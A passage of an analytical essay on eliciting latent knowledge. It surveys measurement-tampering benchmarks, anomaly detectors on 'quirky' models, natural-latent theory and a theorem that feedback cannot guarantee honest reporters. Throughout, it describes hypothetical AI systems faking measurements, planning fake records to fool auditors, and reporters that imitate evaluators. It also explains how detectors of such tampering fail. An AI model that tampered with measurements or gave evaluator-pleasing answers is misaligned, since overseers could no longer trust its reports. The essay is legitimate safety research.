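| Robber | Removes the last item, which is the glass | Removes the last item, which is the diamond |
| What remains | The diamond | The rock |
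| Measurements | All favourable | All favourable |

The robber runs the same command in both cases, so a detector has to determine what the protector's code did to the list and to the measurements. Roger and colleagues generated thousands of such actions from 29 easy templates, which never produce a fake positive, and 76 hard ones. The trusted examples use only the easy templates.

The other three datasets have the same structure but very different contents.

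| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | How fakes arise | Fakes among untrusted positives in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | The diamond is still in the list | Shine, hardness, description | Substitute objects and rewritten functions | 20% |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story makes its target profit | An auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank and examines transactions | The AI plans a fake website, fake calls and fake records | About 45% |
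| Text properties | A text meets the last condition in a list | The edited text contains positive emotion, predictions and a reference to a film | Other conditions trigger similar edits | About 9% |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Results of 5 to 10 tests | A wrong program passes every test | About 11% |

GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the "truth" about the profit for the stories, so a detector's score measures how well it agrees with GPT-4.

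### Four ways to find a fake

Roger and colleagues first fine-tuned a language model to predict each measurement and whether all of them would be favourable. They could then train a linear probe on the model's internal state, using the trusted set. But a direct translator and a human simulator would both fit that set, so the probe may become either one. Four other techniques are meant to steer training towards truthful answers.

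*Probing for evidence of tampering* trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones in which the measurements disagree. If the list has the hardness of a diamond but its description mentions no diamond, something has probably interfered. The hope is that the probe will also recognise tampering that succeeded completely.

*Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones. In the vault data, four out of five untrusted positives are real, so most of the examples the probe is trained to label untrusted contain a diamond. The technique works only if the fakes differ more from the trusted examples than the real untrusted positives do, so that the probe labels the fakes untrusted with more confidence.

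*Probing after concept erasure* removes the information that the measurements look good, then trains the probe. It takes the average internal state for untrusted examples whose measurements are all favourable and subtracts the average for the other untrusted examples. It then deletes the resulting direction from every internal state, so a probe trained on the trusted set has to use other differences to identify the positive examples.

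To see how this can work, suppose the internal state has just two coordinates, one for good-looking measurements and one for the diamond's presence. Real positives are at (1, 1), fakes at (1, 0), and all other examples, the negatives, at (0, 0). If one in five positives is a fake, the average positive is at (1, 0.8), so concept erasure deletes the direction from (0, 0) to that point. Afterwards, the real positives are 0.16 away from the negatives on one side, and the fakes are 0.62 away on the other. A probe that learns to score real positives above negatives will therefore score fakes lowest. If half of the positives were fakes, the real ones would be 0.45 away from the negatives, giving the probe a larger difference to learn from. This fits the experiments, in which concept erasure did better than the other probes when fakes were common relative to real positives.

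*Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the whole model. It trains the predictions of individual measurements on all the data, but trains the combined prediction only on the trusted examples and the untrusted examples with at least one unfavourable measurement. In this smaller set, all the measurements are favourable only when the diamond is there. If the model computes the diamond's presence and the signs of tampering separately, the individual predictions need both, but the combined prediction may come to depend on the diamond's presence alone.

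### How well the techniques worked

In the vault, probing for evidence of tampering reached an AUROC of 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91, and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Concept erasure also beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues contradict themselves by writing in one place that no technique comes close to a probe trained on the correct labels, and in another that four do. An AUROC of 0.93 means that the best technique still ranks the fake above the real diamond in about 7% of pairs.

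Roger and colleagues chose a cutoff without correct labels by treating the scores as a mixture of two bell curves. They aimed to let through 5% of the fakes, and the two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 that let through 3.8% of fakes would also reject about 38% of the real diamonds.

The reasoning behind exclusion fine-tuning probably has little to do with its success. Training only the combined prediction, with the same examples left out, gave an AUROC of 0.90 without any training on individual measurements.

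Results on the other datasets were weaker. On the stories, all three probing techniques beat the baselines but stayed well below a nearly perfect probe trained on the correct labels, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. Probing for evidence of tampering and dirtiness probing both beat the baselines on text properties, but no technique beat them on function correctness.

The vault detectors did about as well on attacks built from templates left out of training as on attacks from templates they had seen. However, scrambling the code's keywords and symbols hardly changed the scores, which suggests that the model relied mostly on patterns in the data instead of its knowledge of Python. It may have learned quirks of the program that generated the examples. The examples were also fixed in advance, so no planner searched for fakes that the detector would miss.

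### A tampered sensor and a stolen diamond

Suppose the protector adds shiny glass to the list as a decoy and the robber does nothing. The diamond is safe, but the shine measurement no longer shows that it is there, because the glass would make the measurement favourable even without the diamond.

| State | All measurements favourable | Grouped by outcome | Grouped by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
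| Diamond there, measurements intact | Yes | Good | Clean |
| Diamond there, measurements compromised | Yes | Good | Tampered |
| Diamond gone, measurements faked | Yes | Bad | Tampered |
| Diamond gone, measurements intact | No | Bad | Clean |

Detecting tampering is therefore a different target from detecting that the diamond is gone. If all the measurements are favourable, a planner that accepts only states without tampering never accepts a theft, but it rejects some plans that would keep the diamond safe. For example, if the decoy costs 0.05 and guards cost 0.20, this planner chooses the guards, while a planner that groups states by outcome can use the decoy.

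Roger and colleagues excluded examples with a safe diamond and a compromised measurement from their test data, although these made up half of the data they generated. They reasoned that either kind of detector could remove a system's incentive to tamper. That is reasonable for training a system, where wrongly punishing a good result does less harm than rewarding a fake. But without those examples, the vault scores don't show which of the two targets a detector learned.

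The difference matters more when someone else does the tampering. A thief may loop the camera and then run into a guard. The owners want to reward the system for that guard, but the evidence of tampering looks much the same as after a successful theft. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that an approach based on such evidence can't separate the two cases.

A bad outcome can also occur without tampering. In one example from the function dataset, a program is supposed to add two numbers but doubles the first. It passes both tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, because doubling gives the right answer when the numbers are equal. Even a perfect tampering detector would find nothing wrong here.

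### Later attempts at anomaly detection

After the benchmark appeared, a reader of the LessWrong post *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* released a model that predicts the vault's measurements, so others can try new detectors without training such a model themselves. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested anomaly detection on "quirky" models, which use an unreliable method when the prompt contains the name "Bob". An earlier detector had reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on such models, but it only had to distinguish the names in the prompts. EleutherAI made the task harder by using many names and testing on ones that weren't in the detector's training data. It also trained the detectors on easy questions and tested them on hard ones.

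The best method for judging one answer at a time was simple. It takes the average μ of the model's activations on trusted examples and their covariance Σ, which describes how they vary together, and gives new activations a the score

D² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ).

This method measures how far an example is from the trusted average, giving more weight to directions in which the trusted examples vary little. It reached an average AUROC of 0.87 on a version of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model. A method that examined the whole batch of test examples together reached 0.94, probably because one repeated kind of anomaly is easier to spot in a large group.

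Scores varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. They were nearly perfect on several tasks, but every method had trouble with science questions and with judging the sentiment of a text. The science data were unusually difficult because over 95% of the correct answers were "true" in training and over 95% were "false" in the test.

These detectors picked up which method produced an answer, whether or not the answer was wrong. The unreliable method sometimes gives the same answer as the reliable one, and EleutherAI counted those cases as anomalous too. The best batch detector reached 0.93 when the two methods agreed and 0.96 when they disagreed. For someone who only wants to catch wrong answers, many of these detections would be false alarms, like the decoy in the vault.

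EleutherAI also tried methods closer to tracing causes. Attribution patching estimates how much each part of the network contributes to an answer, and the detector checks for unusual patterns in these estimates. This worked better than raw activations on a task about whether one statement follows from another. But according to EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of these methods consistently beat those using only activations. Two other ideas did worse. A probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements averaged 0.64, and measuring how much answers changed when the question was rephrased did no better than chance.

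The good results also depended on the model. In EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, detection on tasks other than arithmetic was much worse for Llama 3.1 8B than for Mistral, although both had the same training. Llama's internal states in the two contexts were closer together. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. The paper suggests that the methods may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use probably requires advances in both detection and evaluation.

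These failures count against easily computed substitutes for explanation more than against the Alignment Research Center's full proposal, because distances between activations don't explain why a model makes a prediction. But researchers have been able to test only the substitutes.

### Fakes that leave no failed attempts behind

Probing for evidence of tampering was the most successful technique on both the stories and the vault. It depends on failed attempts at tampering. If a thief loops only one of two cameras, their footage doesn't match. A probe may learn from such cases what tampering looks like inside the predictor, and then detect the tampering when a thief loops both.

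Some kinds of tampering may never fail halfway. If both cameras send their footage through one cable, a device on that cable either replaces everything or does nothing. Training a system to get good measurements also discourages visible failures. Roger and colleagues expect that its data might then contain many real positives and many complete fakes, but very few cases where the measurements disagree. They suggest staging partial tampering, or training a copy of the system to tamper carelessly in a safer environment. Either would help only with attacks similar to the ones it produces.

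Measurements can also disagree without tampering. In the function dataset, a program with an honest mistake may fail one test and pass the rest, so disagreement is weak evidence of tampering. The text dataset has the same problem. Roger and colleagues think this makes both datasets less realistic, and they are unsure whether their techniques failed on them for that reason or because the techniques have real weaknesses.

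Even with plenty of failed attempts to train on, the probe may learn to predict what the auditor will notice instead of whether tampering occurred. Such a probe can fit its training data, but it is a human simulator for the question of tampering, because the auditor notices nothing when a fake succeeds. In one version of the stories, the text stated outright whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, and probing for evidence of tampering stopped working. Training a whole new model on the same task worked much better, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 for some versions, presumably because that model had not first learned to predict the auditor's findings.

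### The need for trusted cases

All of these methods also need trusted cases, in which the owners know that the measurements are right. If fakes among these cases are more common than ε allows, a sub-explanation must include some of the tampering to count as plausibly good, and similar fakes may pass later. Finding trusted cases is less demanding than labelling every kind of fake, because the owners never have to recognise an attack they don't understand. But the measurements must be reliable when nobody tampers with them. Roger and colleagues think this is possible for concrete results that show up soon, such as whether a power plant is generating electricity. They are less hopeful about work like AI alignment research, where people may recognise a good result only once the whole problem is solved.

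Trusted cases are also likely to be simpler than the ones that matter. The trusted programs in the function dataset have at most four lines, and the trusted stories use very simple English. On the stories, probes trained only on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fakes above real successes. Some feature associated with success in the simple stories was apparently associated with fakes in the complicated ones.

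The predictor may also process simple and complicated plans in entirely different ways. An honest but complicated plan would then resemble the trusted cases no more than a fake does. The detector would flag both, and if the owners relaxed it enough to accept the honest plan, it might accept the fake too.

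## Using variables recorded in many parts of the world

A tampering detector needs trusted cases because it learns what a good outcome is from examples. Another proposal defines the outcome by the traces it leaves. A theft changes what lies on the pedestal, what the thief carries and which stones dealers later see, while a looped camera feed changes only the footage. The grouping could therefore be made to predict how separate parts of the world depend on one another. Human judgments would be treated like any other event in the world.

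Using these variables is meant to help with the pointers problem. A system that pursues human values has to connect its own goals to the concepts people use, and according to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, tracking "quoted human concepts" is not enough. A human simulator tracks only these quoted concepts.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out which concepts must have a counterpart in another model. They start from the problem, made famous by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two models can make identical predictions with entirely different internal variables.

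### Mediation and redundancy

Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world and Λ a latent variable. Λ is a *mediator* if the parts are independent once someone knows its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

The variable Λ is *redundant* if each part alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A natural latent meets both conditions.

Temperature is the standard example. Once a gas in a closed container has settled down, measuring either of two well-separated regions gives almost exactly the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. It is also a mediator, because someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the molecules in one region by studying those in the other. The molecules' chaotic motion has scrambled everything else the regions had in common.

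Both conditions hold only approximately here, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The redundancy error for a part Xᵢ is H(Λ | Xᵢ), the uncertainty about Λ that remains once Xᵢ is known. The mediation error is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information the parts still share once Λ is known.

Whether a variable is redundant depends on the size of the parts. One roll of a die gives little evidence of whether the die is biased, so the bias is far from redundant over single rolls. But the first 500 rolls and the next 500 give nearly the same estimate of the bias, so it is a good natural latent over the two batches. The atoms on the pedestal likewise have to be treated as one part, because no single atom shows whether a diamond is there.

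The rule that groups states by predicted judgment also works with a second part of the world, X₂, in place of the verdict. Two conditions of X₁ go in the same group if they give X₂ the same probabilities. If an exact natural latent exists, its values are these groups, and grouping the conditions of X₂ by what they predict about X₁ gives matching groups.

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem concerns two latent variables. If Λ mediates between the parts and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′. Anything the parts have in common has to go through Λ, and Λ′ is something they have in common. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* restates the proof using entropies, and the argument needs only two inequalities:

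H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁)

I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

The first divides the uncertainty about Λ′ into what X₁ would remove and what it would leave. The second holds because X₂ nearly determines Λ′, so X₁ can't say much more about Λ′ than it says about X₂. Together they give

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

The right-hand side is zero if both conditions hold exactly, and the errors add up if they hold only approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side comes up more often in the first batch. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that result, and by their general bound, the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

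### Translation between two models

Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a model of the world. Their models give the same joint probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and each model has a latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" half follows from the main theorem, since Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant. For the "only if" half, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because a part trivially mediates between itself and anything else. Alice's latent must be a function of his in both cases, so each part alone must determine it.

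So if the vault's owner values something that is a natural latent in her model, the predictor's latent determines it, however strange the predictor's concepts are. This means there must be an exact map φ from the predictor's latent to hers, and her utility function U carries over as U∘φ. De Blanc had to search for a map from the new model to the old one and accept the best fit.

The theorem doesn't specify the function φ, but an owner who can read the variable from one of the parts can compute φ by having the predictor generate that part from its latent and then reading the variable from the result. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Natural Latents* describes a similar use, in which an AI system updates on observations that people never see and people recover the variable from the system's latent. The same commenter notes that a difficulty remains, because people often care about things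 that typical sensors don't come close to determining.

### How natural is the diamond?

The calculations below apply Wentworth and Lorell's definitions to fakes, which they don't discuss. The two parts are the camera and the pedestal, and the prior is the vault's original one. The camera shows a diamond in every state except the visibly empty one. The variable of interest, D, is whether the real diamond is on the pedestal.

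The pedestal determines D, but the camera doesn't, because it shows the same picture for the diamond, the glass fake and the loop. D is therefore not exactly redundant over any set of parts that includes the camera.

The error is small, though. The picture shows a diamond with probability 0.91, and in 0.90/0.91 of those cases the diamond is real. An empty picture leaves no doubt. If h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p, then

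H(D | camera) = 0.91 × h(0.90/0.91) ≈ 0.08 bits.

Without the camera, the uncertainty about D would be 0.47 bits, so the picture removes most of it. But the appearance of a diamond does even better as a natural latent:

| Latent variable | Left open by the camera | Left open by the pedestal | Information the parts still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real diamond on the pedestal | 0.079 bits | 0 | 0.023 bits |
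| Camera shows a diamond | 0 | 0.024 bits | 0 |

According to the theorem, the appearance must determine D to within 0.079 bits. It leaves exactly that much uncertainty about D, all of it due to the fakes. Anyone who accepts errors of 0.1 bits would conclude that the two variables are the same concept. The second row also describes a model in which Bob has chosen the camera picture as his latent, which is allowed and is in effect the human simulator's choice.

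If every state looks safe and half of them are fakes, H(D | camera) rises to 1 bit, and the camera gives no information about the diamond. Whether the diamond counts as approximately natural therefore depends on how common fakes are, which a planner can change. A low error isn't always reassuring. If the planner loops the camera every time, D is always "no", so anyone who knows this is certain of D and the error falls to zero.

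### Reading the pedestal, the bag and the sales

Suppose instead that the parts are the pedestal's atoms and the thief's bag, and that any diamond missing from the vault is in the bag. Each part then determines D, whatever the camera shows. The redundancy error is zero whether fakes are one in a hundred or one in two.

Later sales of the stone are a less complete record. Suppose thieves sell four out of five stolen diamonds, dealers record every sale, and the visibly empty pedestal and the glass fake both result from thefts.

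| Part of the world | Uncertainty about D under the original prior | Uncertainty if everything looks safe and half are fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.08 bits | 1 bit |
| Sales records | 0.14 bits | 0.39 bits |
| Pedestal's atoms | 0 | 0 |
| Thief's bag | 0 | 0 |

Under the original prior, the sales records are a worse guide than the camera, but they are a better one when fakes are common, because looping a camera doesn't stop a thief from selling the stone. Predicted sales are also more useful than a single real record. If the predictor's latent includes the theft, about 80 of every 100 sales ledgers it generates will list the diamond, and otherwise none will. Reading generated ledgers gives the owner an answer that the loop can't affect, unlike reading generated footage, which gives the human simulator's answer.

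Choosing which parts of the world to check is therefore another way of choosing a target, and it has its own hard-to-detect fakes. If a thief never sells the stone, the theft won't show up in the ledgers. If the thief leaves an atom-for-atom replica, someone could discover the swap by checking the thief's bag but not by checking the pedestal.

The set can include every camera in the building, as long as the pedestal and the bag each determine the redundant variable. Readers of the LessWrong version of *Natural Latents* worked out that the main theorem still holds if only two of the parts determine that variable, and a reply confirmed that two are enough but one is not.

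### Who chooses the parts

Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents can agree on, or will converge on, a way of dividing the world into parts. A reader of an introductory LessWrong post, also titled *Natural Latents*, objects that this may be circular. If the concept "dog" is whatever all dogs have in common, somebody must already know which things are dogs. One answer is that dogs form a cluster in the space of everything that could be measured. The reader replies that there are endless things to measure, and only someone who knows about dogs would pick genomes, fur and barking.

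Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents could communicate by looking for parts of the world over which natural latents exist and using words for those latents. They acknowledge that the agents would still have to find out which words refer to which latents over which parts, which is hard.

Instrument readings are an obvious choice because everyone can inspect them, but a thief can tamper with the instruments. *Condensation and Relevance* gives the readings of scientific instruments as an example of observables that agents could agree on before they share any abstract concepts. If one looped camera feeds a guard's screen, an archive and an insurer's monitor, "the picture shows a diamond" is exactly redundant over all three, even after the diamond is stolen. A search for widely recorded variables would therefore pick out what the picture shows and would not detect the theft.

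Physical parts have the opposite problem, because the owner has no probabilities for arrangements of atoms, so her model can't match the predictor's on them. A predictor trained only on footage may also have no information about the bag. Sales records seem like a reasonable compromise, since people have ordinary expectations about them and they are far from the camera, but someone who understood diamonds and thieves had to think of them.

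Condensation, a newer theory developed by Sam Eisenstat, makes the choice less rigid by allowing many latents at once, each contributing to a particular subset of the observed variables. *A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents* describes how the theory scores a model. For every subset of the observables, it adds up the entropy of all the latents that contribute to any observable in the subset, each conditional on the latents above it, and compares the total with the entropy of the subset itself. A low score on every subset means that a few observables can be described without consulting irrelevant latents. In an example with 36 points in four clusters, a model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones has a perfect score on the full set but bad scores on most subsets. A model with separate variables for the clusters and groups of clusters does well on most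 subsets.

The summary shows that an exact or approximate natural latent can always be turned into a condensation. A condensation gives a weaker kind of natural latent, which can still be determined when any one observable is left out. This weaker condition suits the vault. If the parts are the camera, the pedestal and the bag, any two of them are enough to determine whether the diamond is there, so this can still be determined when one part is misleading.

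Condensation might also separate appearance from fact. The screens would share one latent, while the pedestal, the bag and the sales records would share another. The owner could see which parts each latent contributes to before deciding which latent to value. The separation can't be perfect, because in a perfect condensation it must be possible to recover every latent that contributes to a part from that part alone, and the diamond's location affects the camera but can't always be recovered from it.

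### Values that leave incomplete traces

Some of what people care about may have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell say that one doesn't always exist. An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts obey a constraint that holds with certainty and are otherwise independent. The camera and the pedestal don't meet this condition, because a bare pedestal can occur with either picture. Someone's private pain might be recorded only in one brain. A LessWrong review of an earlier mathematical post, also titled *Natural Latents*, is more optimistic and predicts that shared, redundant information will be common when a model compresses highly redundant observations.

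A variable can also mediate between observations that don't determine its exact value. A reader gave an example in a comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Temperature affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person has goose pimples. Either sign gives as much information about the temperature as both together, but neither gives its exact value. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a stochastic natural latent. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, describes a similar limit in factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden factors. Even when the number of factors is known and their rotation is fixed, the measurements don't fully determine the factors' values.

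The translation guarantee applies to variables that the parts determine, so it would help if every stochastic natural latent had a deterministic one close to it. In the mirror example, the deterministic latent could be whether the temperature is low enough for fog. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in August 2025 that such a latent always exists, but Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, report finding a fatal flaw in it after about 20 hours of work.

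A year later, *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) gave a new proof, which Lorell produced with the help of language models and checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs mechanically. The proof shows that some deterministic latent has a total error at most C times that of any stochastic one. Lorell got C = 1771, and commenters reduced this to 96. One of them also reported a formal proof that C can't be lower than 1.948.

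The size of C matters a great deal in practice. A constant is also a deterministic latent, and its total error equals the information that the two parts share. If they share 1 bit, the result is useful only when the stochastic errors add up to less than 1/C bits, which is about 0.0006 for the original value of C and 0.01 for the improved one. If C were 2, the errors would only need to total less than half a bit.

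The requirement that the two models agree is a more serious weakness. The theorems tolerate errors in mediation and redundancy, but Alice and Bob must assign the *same* probabilities to the parts. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* examines what happens if they agree only approximately. In the vault, suppose the owner's model has no looped cameras, while the predictor gives them a one-in-a-million chance. Their forecasts for an ordinary day would be practically identical. The owner would be certain from the picture whether the diamond is there, and the predictor would be almost certain. But once a planner starts searching for ways to loop the cameras, what happens to the diamond depends on the case where the two models disagree.

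One of the authors confirmed the gap in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Natural Latents*, and expected it to cause trouble when an AI system updates on new information. The author added that a version of the theory based on Solomonoff induction, which weights hypotheses by the length of the programs that express them, partly avoids the problem.

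## Whether feedback on answers can ever separate outcomes from fakes

All five targets respond to the worry that rewarding a reporter for answers people judge correct may teach it to imitate those people. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this worry as a theorem and conclude that no training strategy based on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to make the agent honest, even if all the feedback is correct. How much this rules out depends on the proof's assumptions.

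### Truthful answers and honest answers

One example is an agent that learns to predict whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the code, and the agent earns a reward when its answer matches the label. The developers hope it will later judge code correctly even when the faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Friedl and colleagues draw this as a causal influence diagram. It is a Bayes net with two extra kinds of variable, the decisions an agent makes and the utility that training rewards. Arrows into a decision come from whatever the agent can observe when it decides. Let Y be whether the code is correct, D the agent's answer and E the engineer's best guess. The reward is

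U = 1 if D = E, and U = 0 otherwise.

If the engineer can check correctness directly, an arrow runs from Y to E. If the fault is too subtle for that, the arrow is missing, and Y is latent for the engineer. The agent may know more about Y than the engineer does, even when both have the same data. In another example, a drone sends its laser-scanner readings to a person who can't interpret them.

An answer is *truthful* if D = Y. It is *honest* if it is the value of Y that the agent considers most probable after observing o:

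D = argmax_y P_A(Y = y | o),

where P_A stands for the agent's own probabilities. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is false. A referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen took bribes can also be honest and wrong, even though he had all the information he needed.

Honesty and truthfulness coincide if the agent's observations determine the answer and its model of the world is accurate enough to work it out. This is useful because developers usually can't inspect an agent's beliefs, but they can reward true answers where they know the truth. An agent seeking this reward should give its best guess, so rewarding truth encourages honesty even in an agent that is sometimes wrong.

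Similarly, in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, people do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But the auctioneer has to hand over the object every time, whereas a reporter in use may receive no reward for its answers. Training therefore has to give the reporter a lasting goal of answering honestly.

### Two results about fallible evaluators

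The first result concerns *learnable mistakes*. An evaluator makes them if, for some question in training,

argmax_y P(E = y | o) ≠ argmax_y P(Y = y | o).

Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward. They prove that when the best guess about what the evaluator will say differs from the best guess about what is true, every such agent gives the evaluator's answer. They call an agent that does this an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator doesn't have to be human.

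The vault's original figures show which mistakes matter. Suppose two reporters can both tell which state the vault is in, but one answers honestly and the other predicts the guards' verdict.

| World state | Cases per 1,000 | Honest answer | Simulator's answer | Verdicts matching honest answer | Verdicts matching simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real diamond | 900 | Safe | Safe | 855 | 855 |
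| Visibly empty | 90 | Not safe | Not safe | 88 | 88 |
| Glass fake or looped camera | 10 | Not safe | Safe | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 944 | 953 |

The guards make most of their mistakes by rejecting 45 real diamonds. Neither reporter can predict which ones, so these mistakes count against both equally. The nine or ten fakes that the guards approve are predictable, and they account for the simulator's whole advantage.

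A reporter that received only the footage could not learn to predict the guards' mistakes. A stone on the screen is a real diamond about 99% of the time, so "safe" would be the best guess about both the truth and the guards' verdict. The reporter can learn to predict the mistakes when it has information the guards lack, which is also when its answers are most useful.

For the second result, the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations S but does make some elsewhere. If the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable on S, it *may* produce the simulator. The proof compares two goals:

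- Give the most probable value of Y.
- Give the evaluator's answer E.

The evaluator is always right on S, so the same answers are best for both goals there. Friedl and colleagues call this *goal-environment ambiguity*. In at least one situation outside S, the evaluator is wrong and the goals require different answers. An agent that competently pursues the second goal everywhere earns full reward in training, so an indifferent training strategy may produce it. The argument applies beyond question answering and follows from a more general lemma about goals that agree in training but diverge elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes the same problem informally, saying that the AI has no reason to prefer either goal and might "just flip a coin".

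The situations outside S can be very unusual, but a planner searching for approved plans could still make them common.

### What the theorem leaves open

The word "may" leaves open whether the probability of getting a simulator is one in two or one in a billion. The theorem rules out a guarantee of an honest reporter, which matters because Christiano and colleagues wanted a strategy that works however training shapes the AI's internal workings. But an owner who would accept a 99% chance of an honest reporter can't tell from the theorem whether she has that chance.

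The theorem depends mostly on indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Whether a strategy is indifferent therefore depends partly on what the developers know. If they discovered that gradient descent always learns the honest goal when both goals fit, the theorem would no longer apply, even though the training had not changed.

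They claim more broadly in their abstract that no strategy based on feedback and "only on agent behaviour" produces honesty with certainty. But a training algorithm can favour one of two agents with identical behaviour because of how it searches or how the network is built. The proof doesn't rule out an algorithm that developers know favours the honest agent.

The first result is stated without a "may", but it depends on a demanding definition of capability. An honest reporter that understood the vault perfectly would match 944 verdicts in a thousand instead of 953, so it would not count as robustly capable. Real training often stops short of the highest possible reward, so a reporter might not learn a pattern that adds only nine matches. The first result also assumes that answers affect nothing that matters to the reward except through the reward itself. This could be true during training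 but false once a planner acts on the reporter's answers. The second result doesn't need this assumption.

Both results assume that the developers and the agent share the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out ontology mismatch. The assumption makes the second result more worrying, because the simulator is possible even when nobody has to translate between the developers' variables and the agent's. But it weakens the encouraging result that rewarding truth leads to honesty, because, as they point out, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be to a question about something with no counterpart in the agent's model.

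Their definition of honesty also covers only a single best guess. A reporter that is 51% sure the diamond is there is honest when it answers "yes", but a planner needs to know how sure the reporter is.

### Which premises the five targets reject

Improving the evaluator's judgments addresses the premise that she makes mistakes outside training. If she were right in every situation where people use the reporter, it wouldn't matter which goal the reporter had learned. Debate and staged thefts can make the goals diverge in fewer situations, but the theorem still applies if any remain. Even then, a simulator would imitate a better judge, so a fake that passes would be harder for a planner to find.

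A designer who models the judge's beliefs no longer treats the verdict itself as the reward. If the designer's model of the guards' beliefs is accurate, the guards' predictable mistakes no longer favour the simulator, so this approach can avoid the first result. The second result still applies in another form, because several sets of values may fit all the feedback. The designer also still needs a way to find out whether the diamond is there in a new case.

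Asking what the predictor knows means looking at more than behaviour. Two reporters can give the same answers but compute them differently, so a penalty or probe may separate them when feedback can't. The theorem doesn't apply if developers know that the penalty or probe favours honesty, but the penalties have known counterexamples, so developers can't yet be sure of this in every case. The probes on "quirky" models are some evidence against indifference, because they mostly tracked the correct answer even though the model's own answer would have fitted their training equally well.

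Tracking how the measurements came about also uses the internal computation, but it has its own ambiguity, because the trusted cases fit both "the diamond is safe" and "the diamond is safe for the usual reason". The Alignment Research Center's basic method uses the second description, so it may reject a clever new way of protecting the diamond. In principle, it avoids the dangerous error of accepting a fake, provided that someone can find the explanations it needs.

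If the target is variables recorded in many places, Y may no longer be latent for the evaluator. Friedl and colleagues use Neptune as an example of a variable that stopped being latent. Astronomers inferred the planet's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. In the diagram, the telescope adds an arrow from the planet to Galle's decision. Predicted sales records could do something similar for a theft, but the ambiguity disappears only if the records always reveal the theft. Variables recorded in many places are also the only target with a theorem about translating between different sets of variables, although the theorem requires the two models to assign the same probabilities to what they describe.

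### Treating verdicts as evidence

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system that would learn from statements marked as observations or claims. "A guard said the diamond is safe" would be a separate statement from "the diamond is safe". The system would estimate the probability of each statement given a prior and all the data, and would get no reward for answers that people like. A guard who is fooled by looped footage would do less harm, because the record that he said "safe" is accurate even if the diamond is gone.

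The difficulty is ensuring that "the diamond is safe" keeps its intended meaning. Bengio and colleagues want to use the broader pattern of evidence to settle this, but they describe only the requirements for marking statements, not a finished method. If no data distinguish whether the diamond is safe from whether it looks safe to people, the choice between these meanings depends on the prior and on what training happens to find.

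They argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. However, the simple rule "report what people would conclude" could produce that coordination, so the argument also depends on this rule being rare. The argument's guarantees are relative to what a reasoner could conclude from the data, and those conclusions can be wrong.

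Friedl and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote this proposal, say their results cover non-agentic systems such as an earlier version of the proposal. But their second result would still apply only if training favored neither the honest predictor nor the simulator.

### How any set of answers can come out true

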